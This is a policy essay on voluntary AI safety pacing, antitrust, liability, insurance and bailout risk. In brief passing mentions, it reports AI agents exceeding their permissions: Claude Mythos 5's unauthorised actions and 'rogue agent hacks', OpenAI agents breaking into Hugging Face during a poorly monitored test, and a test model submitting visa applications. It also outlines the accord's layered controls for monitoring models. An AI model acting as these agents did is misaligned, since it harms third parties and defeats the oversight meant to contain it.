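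Safety practices have spread from company to company. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable frameworks by May 2024. In June 2026, Amodei was encouraged that Anthropic's peers now agreed with positions it had advocated for years. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and 17 days later it and five other companies signed an accord calling for outside evaluation.

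It is much less clear whether recruits caused any of this. Governments were also asking for safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, and the accord came after a summer of alarming incidents. Amodei doesn't count the practices that spread or the rivals that changed, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his strategy works. The practices may also weaken as they spread. For example, an outside auditor may check a company's controls without having the continuing, employee-like access that Anthropic promised its evaluators.

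Mowshowitz likes the recruitment mechanism but worries that people who want a job at Anthropic will praise whatever they think it values, and that its rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care. His bigger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which induces others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also concedes that a company can push others to raise their standards without being in the lead, though less strongly. This concession weakens his case, because slowing the race could be worth some loss of influence. In reply, Amodei points to the times when Anthropic gave up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

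The race to the top probably works well for spreading practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt. A company that loses a few recruits because it has no outside evaluators can bring evaluators in without falling far behind. Pacing is harder to spread because a company that slows down loses its position, and many ambitious researchers want to work wherever the newest models are.

### Slowing down alone

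Some companies have slowed down without any agreement. Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI. But these pauses are weak evidence of voluntary restraint, because a company whose agents have just attacked third parties has little choice but to pause.

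Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next models from November to January is better evidence. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, which delayed some launches. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to safety and security work. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving future models.

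Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But in September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would need about nine such delays to gain even one year, and its rivals would have to wait as well.

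Outsiders also can't confirm that the delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought that a whistleblower would expose a fake delay, which is plausible but hard to rely on. A third, RogerDearnaley, observed that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn, so Anthropic may not have fallen far behind it. Google DeepMind showed fewer signs of slowing. Constantin reports that one day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the ability of its Gemini models.

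Anthropic's policy limits how long it will hold back alone. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but Anthropic revised this commitment in early 2026. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic will now delay a dangerous model only while it believes it is well ahead of its rivals. A reader's comment under *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a work of fiction, quotes an appendix to the revised policy. The reader takes it to mean that Anthropic must delay until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or has lost its lead.

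Anthropic can stop delaying once rivals catch up and still keep its other safeguards, so Atlas Daily goes too far in concluding that "all bets are off" at that point. But the revised policy does make Anthropic resemble the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, whose caution depends on the size of its lead. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies have put in writing that a careless rival could lead them to relax their own precautions, which is the opposite of a race to the top.

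There is a respectable argument for these clauses. RogerDearnaley supposes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. On those numbers, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic argues in a report that a single laboratory that stopped would fall behind without making AI much safer overall. Anthropic therefore proposes a pause that takes effect only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries join it and others can verify that they have stopped. However, every company can apply RogerDearnaley's reasoning to itself. If the leaders of five companies each believe that theirs is the safest, none of them will stop.

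### Promises made together

Companies can try to escape this problem by making the same promise at the same time. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments, and nine more had joined by the summer of 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect their weights and report what their systems can and can't do, but none of them promised to slow down.

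Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was just over half of the available points. OpenAI came first with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that scored zero may have had good security and kept it secret. But a promise gives rivals little reason to trust a company if they can't see whether the company has kept it.

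OpenAI's score also shows that a company's disclosures can reveal little about its conduct. OpenAI came first in the study because it published the best evidence of having the right policies. A year later, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that the company wasn't monitoring properly. The study could not measure whether managers would act on a warning that threatened a release date.

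At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a more demanding set of promises, and four others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. About a dozen had published frameworks by March 2025, which is a fairly good result given that the promises carried no penalties.

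The promise not to proceed has fared worse. Anthropic's 2026 revision and OpenAI's clause about careless competitors are both hard to reconcile with it, because it contained no exception for a company whose rivals had caught up. Neither company paid a fine, since nobody had the power to impose one. This fits the two-company example well, because companies published documents, which was easy to do, but loosened the promise that might have made them fall behind their rivals.

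The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is the latest attempt. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign. The six companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

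- **Internal controls** to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop it from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company acts on them.

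The accord's four-layer design is sensible and could have helped OpenAI act on the warnings it missed before the Hugging Face attack. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he told journalists the companies were "going to be policing each other." It's unclear how they would do this, because none of the four layers lets one company inspect another. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

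The government has followed up faster than critics of a voluntary accord might have expected. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). An incident at Anthropic prompted its first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

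*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the task force and the six companies agreed to on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board oversight is softer, as each company "will aim" to have its independent committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

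These deadlines give the public something to check, and few of the earlier promises had deadlines. But they are voluntary, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each company will also choose its own auditor, so auditors will depend on the companies for work much as METR depends on them for access. Even a perfect auditor could only detect violations, and if the fine is zero, so is the expected penalty. In practice, a company that broke the accord might lose the White House's favour, which could matter a great deal to firms that want government contracts. But that penalty depends on the president's mood, and Trump has objected to slowing AI down. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies can build more capable models.

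### What antitrust law allows

A company that agreed to more than this could end up in court. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors usually break it by fixing prices or dividing up customers, but an agreement to improve their products more slowly can also harm buyers.

Six days after Amodei published his September essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. They argue that the agreement would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are seeking three times the damages they can prove.

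The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint describes the companies' agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." In his essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that OpenAI's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. According to the plaintiffs, Amodei's request for a waiver proves that the companies knew the legal risk.

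The plaintiffs still have a lot to prove. Several executives have said that slower progress would be good, but that doesn't show that their companies agreed on how slowly to go, and US courts generally want more than similar behaviour before they find a conspiracy. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that the companies were working together, though perhaps only on safety research. The plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. They also don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, so the companies can't win just by showing that they were sincere.

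Sincere concern for safety may not be much of an antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and design dangerous structures. The Court answered that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The case for pacing is similar, since it holds that AI developers who compete on speed will cut corners on safety.

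Courts judge many agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing whether an agreement helps competition more than it harms it. Joint safety research or a common test for dangerous capabilities could well pass, because it leaves each company free to decide when to train and release its models. An agreement between the leading developers to delay their next models by six months would be much riskier legally.

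The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether such cooperation needs special protection. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards, and another preferred that government regulate AI in advance. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but guidance would help. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to sue. The Chamber is a business lobby and quotes only a handful of unnamed experts, but their reluctance to support an exemption is notable because several saw real value in safety cooperation.

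*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The evidence for this is mixed. A waiver could help dominant companies coordinate against consumers or smaller rivals, but Amodei asked for a narrow one, and the lawsuit shows that the legal risk he described was real. Business review letters would also protect companies less than they seem to, because they don't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Similarly, the FTC chairman's place on the task force probably makes a case by his own agency less likely, but it doesn't protect the companies in *Buist*.

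Antitrust law therefore discourages the terms that would make voluntary pacing effective. To keep companies from rushing, an agreement needs exact limits, a way to catch cheats and a painful penalty, which are also the features of a cartel. A vague statement of shared concern is much safer legally but gives a company little reason to believe its rivals will slow down. Lawfare notes that Amodei generally reserves government intervention for problems like this, which no company can solve alone, and for those problems he wants rules that bind everyone.

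### Developers outside the agreement

Even a legal and enforceable agreement would cover only the companies that sign it. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After release, the developer can't withdraw the model, monitor its use or stop users from removing its safeguards. A company that sells access through its own servers can promise to monitor its customers or suspend a model that turns out to be dangerous. An open-weight developer can keep a comparable promise only by not releasing the weights, which means giving up its way of doing business.

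Any pact that restricted open weights would divide the companies that signed the accord in September. In the summer of 2026, nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, The AI Daily Brief reported. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic didn't sign. Companies have legitimate reasons to support open models, which let small firms and researchers use AI without depending on a few suppliers. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells chips to the people who run these models.

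Chinese developers have a further reason to stay out, because a pause among American companies gives them a chance to catch up. An American antitrust waiver wouldn't make their promises easier to check, and they have little reason to let American evaluators into their offices. Some will sign commitments that demand little of them. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, joined the Seoul commitments in 2024. By 2026 its GLM 5.2 was among the models that prompted talk in Washington of banning Chinese open-source AI. If Zhipu expects a ban, it has less to gain from pleasing American officials.

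American companies could delay briefly without China and keep most of their lead, but a long delay would erase it unless their government found some other way to hold Chinese developers back or persuaded Beijing to slow down too. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that leading US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a six-week delay by every American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and the one- or two-year delay that Amodei would like would use up all of it.

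## Who pays when losses exceed what a company owns?

Neither safeguards nor voluntary promises can rule out a disaster, so somebody may have to pay for one. A developer can owe more than it owns in two ways. Its AI may do enormous harm to other people, who then sue the developer, or the developer may borrow heavily, earn less than it expected and fail to repay its lenders. The public has much less reason to rescue lenders and shareholders than victims of a catastrophe, because lenders and shareholders took the risk in the hope of a profit, while the victims never agreed to it.

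### Why the threat of lawsuits deters too little

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion a year. The firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year.

Suppose that a precaution costing $20 billion a year would halve the risk. Society would save $50 billion a year, so the precaution is worth buying. But the firm would save at most $5 billion, so it would be at least $15 billion a year worse off. A firm that cared only about money would skip the precaution, even if it knew that a court would hold it liable for every dollar of harm.

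Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. The victims would probably do even worse than these numbers indicate, because a company's market value mostly reflects the profits investors expect. Much of that value would vanish on the day of the disaster, and the victims would have to divide whatever cash, computers and buildings remained.

There is good evidence that firms respond to this incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of this response, and also found that compulsory insurance can help. In one, Judson Boomhower studied Texas oil and gas producers after the state made them buy bonds to cover cleanup costs. Production moved from small firms to larger ones, and pollution fell.

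According to Trout, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion judgment, but in mid-2025 it would have bankrupted many start-ups, possibly including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 came to about $81 billion, so Anthropic could now probably survive such a judgment, but no developer could pay for $10 trillion in harm.

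Trout was surprised to conclude that other problems, such as the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders, probably distort developers' decisions more than limited assets do. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The guess is plausible, but $20 billion is small next to the harms that developers themselves warn about, and any chief executive would take a bill for the full $100 billion a year seriously.

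Amodei's wish to keep existing tort liability is therefore welcome but doesn't solve this problem.

### What insurers cover

Insurance can close part of the gap. An insurer that bases premiums on risk makes a company pay for some of the expected harm every year, before any accident, and can offer a discount for taking precautions. But Trout estimates that private insurers would cover a single company for at most about $20 billion, which is 0.2% of the harm in the example. US property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital, and they also need it for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

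AI losses may also arrive all at once. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because only a few burn down in a normal year. If thousands of businesses depend on the same model, a single flaw could produce thousands of claims in the same week. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* cites figures from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI systems. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could do around $100 billion in direct damage, with wider losses in the trillions if insurers, customers and investors all pulled back. AIUC gains customers when people worry about such losses, so its figures may be too high.

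The market for smaller losses is unsettled. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, read insurers' regulatory filings for a September 2026 report. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses but most policies don't mention AI at all, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI.

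Insurance policies that don't state whether they cover a risk can be expensive for both insurers and customers. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world and crippled the drug maker Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that said little about cyberattacks. The insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, and the parties fought in court for years before settling. An insurer that hasn't decided whether it covers losses from AI can't set aside the right amount of money, and its customers won't know whether they are covered until they make a claim.

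Start-ups and a few specialist insurers are offering new products to fill the gaps that larger insurers leave (Trout, 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). Lloyd's of London has a policy for losses caused by AI hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) predicts that worries about insuring AI will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted, noting that cyber insurance also began with tiny policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the US.

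Private insurers can probably cover ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot that invents a discount. But if AI insurance grew as large as US cyber insurance, insurers would need six years to save enough for one $100 billion disaster, even if they set aside every dollar of premium.

The developers themselves seem to have had little insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was insured for up to $300 million against new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

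### What Anthropic told its investors

That detail comes from the filing that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. US law requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. They run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

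Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It wrote that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its models might improve faster than it could put adequate safeguards in place. It also warned that a serious incident at another developer could hurt Anthropic.

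Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers adds that Anthropic has given some customers uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses without limit. A large accident could therefore produce claims from Anthropic's customers as well as from third parties.

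The length of these warnings is poor evidence of danger. Lawyers list every problem they can think of in such filings because shareholders find it hard to sue over a disclosed risk. But the warning about insurance matches Trout's independent estimate, and a company trying to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate it. Investors bought the shares anyway, which can be rational because a shareholder can lose no more than the price of the share, however many people a disaster harms.

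### A mutual insurer for AI developers

If ordinary insurers won't cover catastrophes, developers could insure one another. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped for this job, and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong.

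Each developer would pay premiums into a common fund, which would pay victims if a member caused a catastrophe. A careless member would put the others' money at risk, so they would have a reason to inspect it and raise its premium. They would also know what to look for, since they build similar systems. Safety research would be easier to fund too, because the members would share the cost of work that benefits them all.

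Insurers have long promoted safer building. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes the mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city's crowded wooden houses often burned down. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. Insurers still influence building standards. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they grade how strictly each US community enforces its building code and set prices accordingly.

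Nuclear power is a closer precedent. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US plant owners set up a mutual insurer and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their safety. The institute can be tough on its members. Trout describes a case in which it gave federal regulators damning information about a plant's owner, and two of the owner's top executives lost their jobs.

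But the owners did this only after an accident frightened them. Trout doubts that AI developers would form a mutual unless required to, because the most overconfident companies are the least likely to buy insurance. He wants the government to require insurance for catastrophes and to forbid developers from meeting the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the single company it covers. A captive only moves money around within the company, so nobody outside has a reason to check the risk. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also favours compulsory insurance, arguing that an insurer that must pay for accidents will judge safety more honestly than an auditor that loses nothing when it is wrong.

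A mutual would have serious weaknesses. It might have only half a dozen members, who use similar methods and could suffer similar failures in the same year. Unless the government approved the arrangement, having competitors set each other's standards could also invite the antitrust trouble that safety agreements already face. Insurers have sometimes made matters worse, for example by hiring lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information after cyberattacks. Trout finished most of his research before joining AIUC, which didn't pay for it, but he, Kvist and Dattani all work for the company, which would benefit if AI insurance became compulsory.

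One way to raise more money for victims is to make developers share any liability that one of them can't pay, which would also give rivals a reason to watch each other (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). If five firms worth $1 trillion each shared the liability in the earlier example, their combined $5 trillion would cover only half of the harm, and the bill could bankrupt four firms that had done nothing wrong.

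AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest, but investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds work well for hurricanes because wind speed is easy to measure. A clear trigger for an AI catastrophe would be harder to write, and investors might struggle to sell the bonds just when worry about AI became widespread.

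### Lessons from nuclear power and terrorism

No private scheme can cover trillions of dollars in losses, so many proposals have the government back the insurers. The US already does this for nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks.

| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorist attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Main law** | Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, 2002 |
| **Who pays first** | The plant's insurer, up to $500 million | Each affected insurer, up to 20% of its relevant premiums from the previous year |
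| **Who pays next** | All reactor operators, up to about $166 million per reactor | The Treasury pays 80% and the insurer 20% |
| **Cap** | About $16 billion per accident | $100 billion per year |
| **Above the cap** | Congress decides | Congress decides |
| **What the state got in return** | Compulsory insurance, and operators who give up many legal defences after a serious accident | Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the Treasury can recover money through later surcharges on policyholders |

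In 1957 private insurers would insure a nuclear plant for at most $60 million, and companies refused to build plants without more protection. The government promised another $500 million and capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced the government's share with payments from the industry, so every reactor operator in the country must now contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the limits.

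The terrorism scheme began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers stopped offering cover. If an insurer that collects $5 billion a year in relevant premiums faces $3 billion in claims after an attack, it pays the first $1 billion, which is 20% of its premiums, and 20% of the remaining $2 billion, for a total of $1.4 billion. The Treasury pays the other $1.6 billion. The scheme paid nothing in its first two decades, but it brought insurers back into the market.

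The nuclear scheme protects taxpayers better than the terrorism scheme, which charges insurers nothing in advance. The nuclear industry, not the Treasury, now pays for all damage up to the cap, and victims of a serious accident don't have to prove negligence. It makes sense to demand more of plant operators because they can prevent accidents, while a terrorist attack depends on the attacker's decision. AI could cause both kinds of disaster. A developer whose agents escape during a test is like the plant operator. A developer whose model helps a terrorist make a pathogen has less control over the outcome, though its filters still affect the risk.

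*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining features of both schemes. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses, and the government would reinsure rare disasters, meaning it would insure the insurers. The pool would be affordable at first, since six large developers could match the nuclear industry's $16 billion by promising about $2.7 billion each. Covering $1 trillion would take about $167 billion each, and many of the harms people fear are larger than $1 trillion.

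Unlimited liability doesn't ensure that a company can pay for all the damage it causes. Japanese law put no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but after the Fukushima accident of 2011 the operator, Tepco, couldn't pay. The government estimated the total cost at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. It lent Tepco enormous sums and took control of the company, a rescue that nobody had priced in advance. It did so partly because millions of people needed Tepco's electricity and the accident's victims needed the company to stay in business.

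### The argument over a federal backstop

The dispute over public support for OpenAI began with its construction costs. Altman said that by November 2025 the company had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for computing power, while its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year.

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House's science and technology office, asking the government to extend an existing tax credit to AI data centres, the makers of AI servers, and grid equipment such as transformers. The credit repaid 35% of the cost of building chip factories in the US. For a $10 billion data centre, it would be worth up to $3.5 billion. A company can take this credit in cash even if it owes no tax, so it could help businesses that were losing money. OpenAI also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers that supply the industry.

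Nine days later OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was seeking financing help from banks, private equity and perhaps government. She said a federal "backstop" or guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let the company borrow more against its equipment. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point."

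David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied the next day: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He said that the US had at least five major frontier developers and that others would take the place of any that failed. He also gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, writing that he didn't think anyone had asked for a bailout. He said the administration wanted to help by making permits and power easier to obtain.

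Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that a company that made bad decisions should fail. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. He had earlier said that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He wrote that he had meant catastrophes such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and that he didn't think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies.

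Friar's remark is hard to dismiss as a slip, because she correctly explained how a guarantee would help. If lenders think a $100 billion loan has a 3% chance each year of becoming worthless, they will want roughly an extra 3% in interest, or $3 billion a year. A free government guarantee would save the borrower that money by moving an expected loss of $3 billion a year to taxpayers. However, OpenAI's letter asked for guarantees for manufacturers, and no public document shows that OpenAI ever formally requested one for its own data centres.

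A tax credit costs the government an amount known from the start, whether or not the company succeeds, while a guarantee may cost nothing for years and then cost the full loan in the middle of a crisis. Altman denied that OpenAI wanted the guarantee, but the company did ask for the credit, so he was not refusing public money.

Less than a year later, OpenAI's Ohio data centre had the kind of guarantee Friar had described, but from Nvidia instead of the government. This is better for taxpayers as long as Nvidia can pay.

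### Warnings about AI debt

Several critics doubt that politicians would stick to Sacks's promise in a crisis. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, estimated in a Wall Street Journal article, *No AI company is too big to fail* (November 2026), that investment in AI would reach nearly $1 trillion that year and that the industry already made up 3.6% of the US economy. Large technology companies used to pay for data centres out of profits, but now borrow more while their spare cash shrinks. Smaller companies borrow billions against chips, buildings and rent they haven't yet received.

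Schiff is especially worried about special-purpose vehicles. A company sets one up as a separate business that borrows money, buys chips or builds a data centre, and leases them to the company. The debt may then not appear in the company's accounts, so outsiders find it hard to tell who will lose money if the company stops paying rent. Banks, private credit funds, insurers and pension funds all lend to the industry, sometimes through these vehicles. Schiff also notes that AI companies may be liable for damage done by their agents, so a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer that was already short of cash.

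Adam Schiff planned to introduce a Senate resolution against bailing out AI companies and their investors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). Such a resolution would state an intention but could not stop a later Congress from voting for a bailout.

Groups that rarely agree support Schiff's warning. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer describes the boom as increasingly like a speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. Writing from the left in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) say executives are already trying to justify one. On the right, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) fears another taxpayer-backed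 bailout in 2027 and recalls that anger over the rescues of 2008 and 2009 helped create the Tea Party movement.

These critics' agreement about bailouts isn't evidence that a crash is coming. Opposing a bailout is popular, and Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis discuss how Democrats could benefit from opposing one. Their strongest point is about the structure of the debt, because hidden losses turned falling house prices into a banking crisis in 2008.

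### Would a collapse spread?

Sacks argues that other developers would replace a failed one, which is fairly convincing as far as customers are concerned. A business that uses ChatGPT could switch to Claude or Gemini, with some cost and delay. A bankruptcy court could also keep the failed developer's models running while it sold the company, since the computers and software would still work.

Lenders and suppliers can't switch so easily. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, traces some of Anthropic's obligations through other companies' filings. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. A separate legal entity bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion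 of that.

If Anthropic failed, SpaceX would lose up to $15 billion a year in revenue. Broadcom might have to pay up to $29 billion, minus the resale value of the chips, and the vehicle's lenders would hold about $6 billion of debt that Broadcom doesn't guarantee. These losses would be painful, but US banks have more than $20 trillion in assets. The failure of one developer probably wouldn't cause a financial crisis if the others stayed healthy.

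The most likely reasons for one AI developer to fail, such as disappointing revenue or a frightening accident, would also make investors doubt the others. Companies might then cancel data centres at the same time, leaving lenders with used chips that nobody wanted. Nearly $1 trillion of yearly investment is about 3% of the US economy, so a sudden halt could cause a recession even if every bank survived.

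In past crashes, the damage to the wider economy depended heavily on debt. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, investors lost trillions of dollars in share value, but the recession that followed was mild because most of the money had come from shareholders. In 2008 the losses fell on banks that had borrowed most of what they lent and had to repay it at short notice, and the whole financial system nearly failed. Schiff reports that AI and technology shares lost $500 billion in the first six days of the Nvidia scandal in November 2026. No banking crisis followed, which suggests that the economy can absorb large losses in share prices. There is little evidence from this episode about whether it could also absorb large losses on debt, because most borrowers were still making their payments.

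How much danger the industry poses to the economy therefore depends on who holds its debt and how much those lenders have themselves borrowed. Regulators could ask banks, insurers and pension funds to report their total exposure to AI, including loans through special-purpose vehicles, before anyone decides whether a rescue would be justified.

A government might also rescue a developer because it considers the company vital to national security, even if its failure would do little economic damage. Trout notes that administrations of both parties increasingly see the industry this way. The government might offer cheap loans or generous contracts, which attract less attention than a bailout. But a catastrophe that angered the public could lead to harsh new rules instead. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the government provided emergency services but BP paid most of the bill, which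 eventually exceeded $60 billion.

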